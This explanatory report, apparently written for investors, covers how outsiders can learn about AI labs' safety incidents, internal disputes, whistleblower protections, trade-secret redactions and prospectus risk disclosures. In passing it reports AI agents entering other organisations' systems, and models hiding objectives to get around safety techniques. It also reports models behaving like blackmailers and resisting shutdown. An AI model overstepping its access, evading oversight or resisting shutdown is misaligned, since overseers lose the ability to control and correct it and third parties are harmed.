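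A long list of published incidents isn't necessarily a sign of good safety practice, because a careless lab can also have many failures and publish them. A lab that reports on itself also chooses how to describe its incidents. Anthropic called its July incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and listed several ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic may have been right, but it was preparing to sell shares, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw the incidents.

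Investors can make the bias worse by marking a lab down for every incident it publishes, because the easiest way for the lab to protect its share price is then to search less. It would be fairer to mark a lab down for failures that continued after a warning, as at OpenAI in June, and for those that outsiders found first. For everything else, investors should ask each lab, including any that has published nothing, how many of its test runs it has searched, when it last did so and how long the oldest incident had gone unnoticed.

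## Finding out about internal safety disputes

An argument between two managers leaves much less of a record than a test incident, which a lab may find in its test records even if nobody noticed it at the time. If the head of testing asks for two more weeks and the chief executive refuses, the accounts, budgets and system cards that investors read can all be accurate without mentioning the dispute.

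Investors have reason to care about internal safety disputes, because an objection shows that someone who had seen the evidence disagreed with the decision-makers. They may learn of a dispute through a board seat, court records, a whistleblower's complaint, a public resignation or a leak to the press, listed roughly from most to least reliable. However, few investors have a board seat, and court records usually become available years after the dispute.

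### Board seats and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, though it had invested $13 billion in the company, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023). Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023) reported that Microsoft learned of Altman's firing one minute before the public did. Court filings that GeekWire examined suggest it had slightly longer. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, and the public announcement came immediately after he was told. Microsoft's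 contract let it veto mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but evidently not decisions about who ran the company.

Microsoft waited much longer for the reasons. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprints an email that Scott sent colleagues that Sunday. He could offer only a "best understanding" that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been at odds with Altman over various issues. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he couldn't get clear answers from board members, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

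Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could help choose OpenAI's next directors without knowing why the last ones had acted. Within four days, Microsoft executives were commenting on candidates for the new board, and Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no" (GeekWire's *New filings reveal who Microsoft favored and opposed for OpenAI's board*).

Microsoft might not have learned much more from a board seat. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release.

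When Sutskever did put his concerns in writing, he sent them only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if Altman learned of the discussions. An investor's board observer is usually entitled by contract to the papers that go to the whole board, and so would not have received this email. A board seat helps an investor find out about disputes that management is willing to discuss in front of the board, but the most serious disputes may be about management.

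### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed because he had filed it too late, but it made the people involved answer questions under oath. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

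One section of Sutskever's 52-page memo dealt directly with safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati seems to have described the same episode when she testified that Altman misled her by saying OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review (Futurism's *Under Oath*).

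Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had believed what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". An investor who had seen the 52-page memo in 2023 would have had only one first-hand source on this point.

The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust* reported that Murati also testified she had wanted Altman to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return for a similar reason. Neither fact shows that they changed their minds about Altman's honesty. People can believe a safety complaint and still back the person they complained about if they think the company would otherwise collapse.

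Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. She said she left because she saw no other job there doing the work she wanted. An investor could have asked about those teams in 2024, without waiting for a trial.

Court testimony is useful because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and the other side's lawyers can question them. Dated messages are better still, because people wrote them before they knew there would be a lawsuit. But jurors heard Murati's evidence two and a half years after the dismissal. By then OpenAI's valuation had risen from about $80 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion, and many investors had bought shares without having that evidence.

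The lawyers also decide what becomes public. GeekWire noted that the exhibits it examined were a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. The judge told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Several witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever had started AI companies, and Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

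### Silence agreements and complaints to regulators

An investor might ask a lab's former employees about its safety disputes, since they know about them and no longer need to please their managers. At OpenAI, their answers would have been unreliable until May 2024, because the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested equity.

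*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the company's terms. After journalists reported on the terms, OpenAI backed down and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

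In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

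The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, and it expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, for example, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower rewards.

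The rule does not protect an employee who tells an investor or a journalist that a test was too short, and a short test does not normally breach securities law. But if the lab had told investors that its testing team approved a release when the team had objected, that might be fraud, and the employee could report it to the SEC. A signed safety statement of the kind described earlier would therefore have a second benefit for investors, because staff who knew it was false could lawfully report it.

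Investors seldom see whistleblower reports. The SEC keeps complaints confidential, so outsiders usually hear of one only if it leads to a case or someone leaks it, as happened with the complaint about OpenAI. An investor can more easily ask for the lab's standard separation agreement and the number of former staff still bound by a non-disparagement promise, neither of which involves technical information.

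### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes reporting duties on labs and protects whistleblowers. A lab may not stop a covered employee from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

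The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or investors. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A researcher who trains models and notices that colleagues have skipped a test probably doesn't qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may help if the employee reports a legal violation.

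Under one provision, large labs must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, and must normally share those reports and the company's responses with directors every quarter. A dispute that would once have stayed in chat messages may now appear in board papers, where a board observer might see it. Stockholders in a listed lab could also ask for the papers under Delaware's inspection law, if they can show a proper purpose.

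Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's employees gained that protection when the company listed in November 2026, and xAI's are covered through SpaceX, which listed in June. OpenAI's employees won't have it until OpenAI lists, though those who report to the SEC have separate protection from retaliation. A federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026.

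The European Union goes further on paper. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects contractors and shareholders as well as employees. It can also protect people who go public, for example if they first reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time. It is less clear how much this helps a researcher in San Francisco.

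### How to weigh a resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, when the company was expected to publish its prospectus within weeks. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. An investor could have asked five questions about the posts.

**The person's role.** Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had been at Anthropic for four months. He would have known how fast the models were improving, but was less well placed to know how the company tested them or decided on releases. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had jointly led one of the safety teams that Campbell testified about, so his complaints about how the company treated safety work deserved more weight.

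Investors can follow up on a safety complaint more easily when it is specific. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An investor could have asked OpenAI for figures on the team's computing power. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned of "interconnected crises" that included bioterrorism, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, but that warning is hard to turn into a question for management.

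Coxon's warning was mostly about the future. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. His first statement was probably the most useful for judging the company's current practice, and it was in Anthropic's favour.

Investors can check whether others confirm such claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Current employees rarely confirm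 such claims under their own names, and these confirmations were awkward for Anthropic, which was then about two months from its listing.

They confirmed a belief about future AI, though, not a lapse at Anthropic. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, but most headlines left this out, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

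Anthropic had not replied by 9 September. A lab's reply is most informative when it admits or disputes a fact, as when OpenAI changed its separation terms. Sometimes the two sides contradict each other, and an investor cannot tell who is right. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

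How much weight a person's criticism of a lab deserves depends partly on what they stand to lose by making it. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, in the same month he left OpenAI, which is reason for slightly more caution. Staff who stay have the most to lose. An employee with $5 million of unsold shares loses $250,000 if a public objection takes 5% off the price, so silence from current staff is weak evidence that they are content.

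Money can also distort support for management. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Many had expected to sell shares soon, and Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost about $25 billion. The letter showed that employees wanted the company to survive, but it was poor evidence of whether the directors' complaints were true.

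Investors should give no weight to how many people view a post about an internal safety dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted.

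### Open letters and press leaks

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The number of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the worry as the view of a few malcontents. But when a lab's leaders sign alongside their staff, the letter is not evidence of a dispute between them, and it doesn't help investors tell labs apart. The 2024 letter was more useful for comparing labs, even with only 13 signatories, because they objected to a contract term that investors could ask to see.

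Leaks to the press are usually the fastest source and the hardest to check, since readers seldom know who is talking or why. The day after Altman's dismissal, Axios cited reports of a rift over how to reconcile OpenAI's technology with its mission of safe AI. The directors' later testimony was mainly about honesty and oversight, with safety as one part of it. An investor who acted on the early reports would have known who was involved but only part of the reason for the dismissal.

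Even when a departure is well known, investors should be wary of supplying a motive that the person has not given. Lichtenberg described Sutskever as resigning in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. When asked under oath why he left, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, though he may have had both reasons.

### The labs' case for arguing in private

Labs have good reasons to keep these arguments confidential. Researchers need to be able to say that a model looks dangerous before they are sure, even if they turn out to be wrong. If every written objection might reach shareholders, managers would discourage staff from writing them, and staff would raise their worries in conversation instead. Sutskever chose a disappearing email partly because he was afraid of leaks. Publishing his memo immediately would also have been unfair to Altman, since parts of it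 rested on claims nobody had checked.

These reasons justify withholding names, messages and half-formed opinions, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding totals. A lab could tell investors each quarter how many staff objected in writing to a release, how many objections led to a delay or another change, and how many reached the board.

Investors would have to read counts of internal safety objections with care, because a lab that welcomes objections will receive more of them. A high number would not be alarming if many of the objections had led to changes. A lab that released several powerful models in a year and reported no objections would deserve more questions, starting with how employees are supposed to raise them.

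## Getting safety information past trade-secret and security objections

A lab that refuses to show an investor a safety document will usually say that competitors would learn its methods, attackers would learn its weaknesses, its lawyers' advice would lose legal protection, or people who want to cause harm would learn dangerous facts. Each reason justifies withholding only some documents, so an investor should ask which reason applies to each document.

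### What makes a fact a trade secret

Under US law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because other people don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal and California definitions, which PPC Land (2026) sets out side by side, differ little.

Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret, which limits what a lab can claim. A testing method that took a year to develop would be valuable to a rival. A lab would want to hide a bad test result mainly because customers and investors would dislike it, and a rival could not use it to build anything. The lab might reply that a rival's sales staff would use the result, but that argument seems weak.

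xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over its training data, shows what reasonable efforts can look like. All employees sign confidentiality terms. They can open only the datasets they need, and their access ends with the project. The company also runs simulated break-ins.

A lab can share a trade secret with investors under a confidentiality agreement, with controlled access, and keep its legal rights. But the US Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about the chemical company Monsanto, that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. A lab that emailed its test methods to prospective investors without an agreement might be unable to stop a rival from using them. The standard venture contract already binds investors to secrecy, though it also lets the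 company withhold confidential material from them.

### Four objections and five kinds of information

The table rates each objection to publishing five things that an investor might want to see.

| Information | Competitors would learn methods | Attackers would learn weaknesses | Legal advice would lose its privilege | Misusers would learn dangerous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test's name | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless it reveals a new danger |
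| Its score | Weak after release, stronger before | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Its method | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong if it includes prompts that worked |
| An incident summary | Weak | Strong until the lab fixes the cause | Strong only for the lawyers' analysis | Usually weak |
| A list of unfixed weaknesses | Moderate | Strong | Weak, unless staff wrote it to get legal advice | Strong |

Labs already publish the names and scores of many tests. xAI told the court that its published results help consumers decide whether a model is worthwhile. Its examples were tests for political bias and for how a model responds when asked to give a wrong answer. A lab that says this would struggle to argue that every score on a dangerous-capability test is a trade secret. Before a release, though, a score can show rivals how strong the coming model is.

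The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed yet. If a lab reports that its safeguards stopped 97 of 100 attacks, attackers learn only that some attacks work, which they probably assumed. A list of unfixed weaknesses would show them where to start, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't solve this, because someone could still steal the list from the investor's email. Until the lab has fixed the weaknesses, an investor can ask how many there are, how serious they are and how long the oldest has been open, without asking for the list.

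Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a company sought or received legal advice. Showing them to an outsider usually ends that protection, often even if the outsider is an investor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A lab therefore has good reason to withhold its lawyers' memo about an incident even from a shareholder it trusts.

But privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. If engineers found on 3 May that a model had reached the internet, telling a lawyer later does not make that date privileged. An investor can ask for a separate factual account instead of the memo. If the lab says it has none because its lawyers ran the whole investigation, the investor should ask whether the engineers ever received the findings they needed to fix the problem.

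The danger of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the model crossed a danger threshold. A criminal might learn from that fact which model to try, but not how to get past its safeguards. An investor who asks for names, scores, dates and decisions will therefore meet few serious objections.

### What the law lets a lab black out

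The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows labs to redact the documents they publish under it when redactions are "necessary to protect" trade secrets, the lab's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The bill does not list embarrassment, a falling share price or legal privilege as grounds for redaction. A lab would seldom need to redact for privilege, since it can write the document without quoting its lawyers.

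In the published version, the lab must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits. For example, a lab could write that it had removed, to protect public safety, two paragraphs on how testers got past a safeguard. The lab must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists the same grounds for redaction and a duty to describe and justify redactions where possible.

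A marked redaction helps investors because it shows that the lab has the information. If the lab says nothing, they can't tell whether it ran the test. But SB 53 requires only summaries of a lab's risk assessments and their results, so a lab can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns labs that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures, which gives them another reason to write short summaries.

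SB 53 gives investors no right to see the unredacted text. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, and in such a suit the attorney general could presumably demand the text as evidence. An investor who sues a lab after an accident might also obtain it from the lab, which should still have it because the law requires labs to keep it for five years.

Investors also cannot see confidential filings. Labs send California's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries on internal use.

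### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI has asked the courts to decide how far a state can override a lab's claim to secrecy. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether the developer cleaned it.

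xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. Its trade-secret argument starts from the claim that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are valuable because rivals don't know them. A rival that learned its sources, for instance, could go and get the same data. Since xAI also guards this information, it says that the information qualifies as a trade secret, and trade secrets are property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that forced publication is such a taking, because the whole value of a secret lies in keeping others out.

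On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

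Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. That weakens xAI's claim somewhat, though the two companies may simply have written very little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners.

xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California's lawyers replied that it still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the case in the lower court, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

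xAI's other main argument, that the law forces it to speak and so violates its right to free speech, matters more for safety information. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' worry that a broad ruling on free speech could also undermine SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten those laws less, and their redaction rules are one likely reason. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that supports AB 2013, expects the courts to lean towards California.

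The constitutional arguments concern what a government may compel, so they don't limit what a lab can agree to tell an investor. An investor can still use the judge's objection to xAI's vagueness in a negotiation. If a lab calls a report a trade secret, the investor can ask which passages are secret and what a rival could do with them, then ask for the rest of the report.

### Ways to share less than everything

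A lab can divide its data room, an online folder of documents for prospective investors, into tiers. Everyone who signs a basic agreement might see the list of tests and the scores, while a few experts read the methods on a screen at the lab's offices and take no copies. xAI already limits its own staff's access by role and by time, so such controls are practical. Courts impose similar controls when they order the parties in a lawsuit to protect AI training data. The investor sees real documents but must trust that the lab included them all. A full index helps, as does a signed statement that the folder contains every test report from a stated period.

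It takes less effort for the lab to write a confidential two-page summary of what it tested, what failed and what it decided, leaving out the methods. This suits a sovereign fund that has given up access to technical information. The investor learns the outcomes but must trust the lab's choice of facts and its wording, and the lab can describe a serious failure as "an area for improvement". Failures are harder to obscure if the investor sets the questions in advance and asks for numbers and dates.

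A lab can let one outside reviewer read everything and report only a conclusion. The investor then doesn't have to rely on the lab's own summary, but does have to trust the reviewer's skill and independence. The wording of the question matters a great deal. A reviewer can answer "Did the lab run every test its safety framework requires?" from the records, whereas "Is the model safe?" invites an opinion. The reviewer should also report any records the lab withheld, including those withheld to protect legal privilege.

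A lab may object to showing its documents to an investor that owns part of a competitor. A fund in that position can name two employees who read the documents, do no work on the rival and tell their colleagues only an agreed conclusion. The fund gets a judgment from people who know what it cares about, but everyone else there has to accept it without seeing the evidence. The lab has to trust the two employees to keep quiet, which is plausible at a large bank but less so at a venture firm where six partners discuss every investment together. The employees will also remember any test methods they read about, so the lab may want them to do no work on the rival for a year afterwards.

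Delayed publication works best against the objection that disclosure would help attackers. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and a lab could similarly promise its investors to publish its safety report after a set delay. Investors would eventually see the whole report, but perhaps only after they have bought their shares. Until it is published, they must trust that it exists and that the lab will not rewrite it.

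Investors don't have to trust a lab as much if it gives them a cryptographic fingerprint of the report at the start. This is a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal the contents but won't match the file if anyone later changes a word. The lab should also fix the publication date in advance, because otherwise it could use a slow repair to justify delaying publication indefinitely.

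### A failed security test at three levels of detail

Suppose a lab hires a team to test whether an intruder could steal its newest model's weights. The testers start with a contractor's ordinary account and copy the weights within four days. No alarm goes off, and the lab's security staff learn of the theft from the testers. The lab fixes two of the three weaknesses the testers used, then releases the model with the third unfixed.

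The lab could tell the public that it tested whether an intruder could steal a model's weights, that it failed the test, and that it expects to finish the repairs by the end of September. Readers would learn what failed, but not how bad the failure was. None of the four objections is strong enough to justify withholding this information.

A confidential version for major investors would add the type of account, the four days, the missing alarm, the number of weaknesses still open, the release date and the executive who approved the release. Knowing that a contractor's account was enough could help an attacker somewhat, so the lab has a fair reason to keep this version confidential until September, but not afterwards.

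The full report names the systems, reproduces the logs and explains the third weakness. One expert could read it at the lab's offices and tell investors whether the confidential version is accurate and whether the September date is realistic. Few investors could use the details themselves, and every extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

An investor can learn more from the confidential version than from the public one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the investor starts with even odds that the lab is careful, and that 20% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones would fail the test. Learning from the public version that the lab failed lowers the investor's confidence that it is careful to 25%. If the confidential version also shows how badly the lab failed, and only 2% of careful labs but 30% of careless ones would fail that badly, the investor's confidence falls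 to about 6%.

If the testers had instead needed an administrator's account and two months, the failure would have been milder. By the same figures, 18% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones would fail this way, so the investor's confidence in the lab would rise from 25% to 38%. A lab with the milder failure would gain by sharing the confidential version. An investor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and still receives only the public version should therefore suspect the worse failure, unless the lab can explain which detail would be dangerous to share.

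## Reading a prospectus for safety information

A private lab can give its major investors a confidential version of a safety report and publish a shorter one for everyone else, but a listed lab has much less freedom to do that. When a lab lists, its early backers lose most of their contractual rights to information. Instead, every investor gets a prospectus, regular reports afterwards and a better chance of winning in court if those documents are misleading.

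### What the law requires before and after a listing

When a private lab sells shares, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids it from lying to buyers about a material fact. The rule also forbids half-truths, statements that mislead because of what the lab leaves out. A buyer who sues must show that the lab meant to deceive or was reckless.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the company Macquarie Infrastructure, that pure silence does not break the rule. The court illustrated a half-truth, which can break it, with a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert. A private lab can therefore stay silent about its tests, but if it tells buyers that it tests every model for biological dangers, it can't leave out that the newest one failed. This means an investor in a private round gains some legal protection by asking specific questions and getting the answers in writing.

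When a company lists its shares, its prospectus must describe the material risks of owning them, known as risk factors, as well as its business, legal disputes, management and finances. No SEC rule specifically requires an AI lab to disclose test results or incidents, so they belong in the prospectus only if they are material.

According to the Supreme Court, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. If an event is uncertain, the company should weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. That is hard to do for a rare disaster. In the earlier worked example, the lab is worth $1,000 billion and an accident would cost its investors $500 billion. Suppose the lab discovers that its newest model has raised the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 6%. The expected yearly loss rises by $20 billion, or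 2% of the lab's value.

Accountants often start from a threshold of 5%, though SEC staff warned in 1999 that a percentage alone can't determine whether something is material. The lab's lawyers could argue that 2% is too little to mention, but it seems a better argument that any reasonable investor would want to know that the chance of losing half the company had tripled. If the lab were part of a group worth $4,000 billion, though, the same $20 billion would be only 0.5%, and the group could more easily justify saying nothing.

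Buyers of newly listed shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it should have included. They don't have to prove intent, and the company has very few defences. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks' lawyers therefore have a reason to question the lab's staff about tests and incidents before the listing. Investors never see the answers, but they benefit if the questions lead the lab to correct its prospectus.

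Damages under Section 11 depend on the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Someone who bought at the first day's close of $97.17 and saw the shares fall to $60 after a hidden incident came to light could recover at most $23 of the $37.17 they lost. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, which becomes nearly impossible once employees and early investors start selling their own shares on the same exchange.

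After listing, a company must file a current report (Form 8-K) when certain events happen. The table compares a listed lab's duties with those of a private lab that has signed the model venture contract.

| Event | Private lab | Listed lab |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold | No duty to tell investors | No specific duty, but an updated risk factor in a later report if the result is material |
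| Someone steals a model's weights | Perhaps a note in the annual accounts | A current report within four business days of deciding that the theft is material |
| The head of testing resigns after objecting to a release | No duty to tell investors | No duty, unless the person is also a director or a top executive |
| A director resigns over a safety disagreement | No duty to tell investors | A current report that describes the disagreement and attaches any letter the director wrote about it |

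The cybersecurity item covers harm to the company's own systems and information. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, so a listed lab could argue that it need not file a current report on a similar event.

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") bars a listed company from giving material news to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, before telling the public. If an executive accidentally reveals such news, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. The company may still tell people who agree to keep the news confidential, but they generally can't trade while they know it. An investor with a question about safety can ask it on an earnings call, where everybody hears the answer.

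### Warnings about things that have already happened

In March 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that this kind of thing could happen. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told them that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court let the case go ahead because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

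Two years later the court applied the same reasoning to Facebook, which had described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding it. Some other courts are more lenient and treat risk factors only as statements about the future. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

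*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company also says that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

Other warnings are still worded as hypotheticals. Anthropic wrote that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". By then Claude had entered real organisations' systems, though not at scale, as Anthropic discloses elsewhere in the prospectus. Courts usually read a prospectus as a whole, so that disclosure probably protects the company. But someone who read only the hypothetical warning might assume that nothing of the kind had happened.

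Investors can also look at how the wording changed between drafts. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that starts with a confidential draft must publish every draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June, before it knew that Claude had entered anyone's systems. Comparing that draft with the October version should show which warnings changed from "could" to "have". Anthropic then filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, so investors who had read only the October version needed to check the amendment for changes.

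### Anthropic's prospectus and the six questions

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus fill 93 or 94 pages, depending on the count. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, which would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed. A chart in the article gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta. Some of the length therefore probably reflects how lawyers now write these documents rather than how dangerous the product is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies stock listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

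The most useful passage about the lab's testing describes the limits of testing. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If so, a good test result in 2027 might be weaker evidence than the same result in 2025. Anthropic also says its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. An investor would still need the system cards to learn which dangers Anthropic tested for and how hard it tried.

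Anthropic is fairly open about the kinds of failure it has seen. Mills reports that Anthropic says AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. But a list of behaviours does not show how often they occurred. The description would fit a model that tried to resist in one of 10,000 tests as well as one that tried in one of ten.

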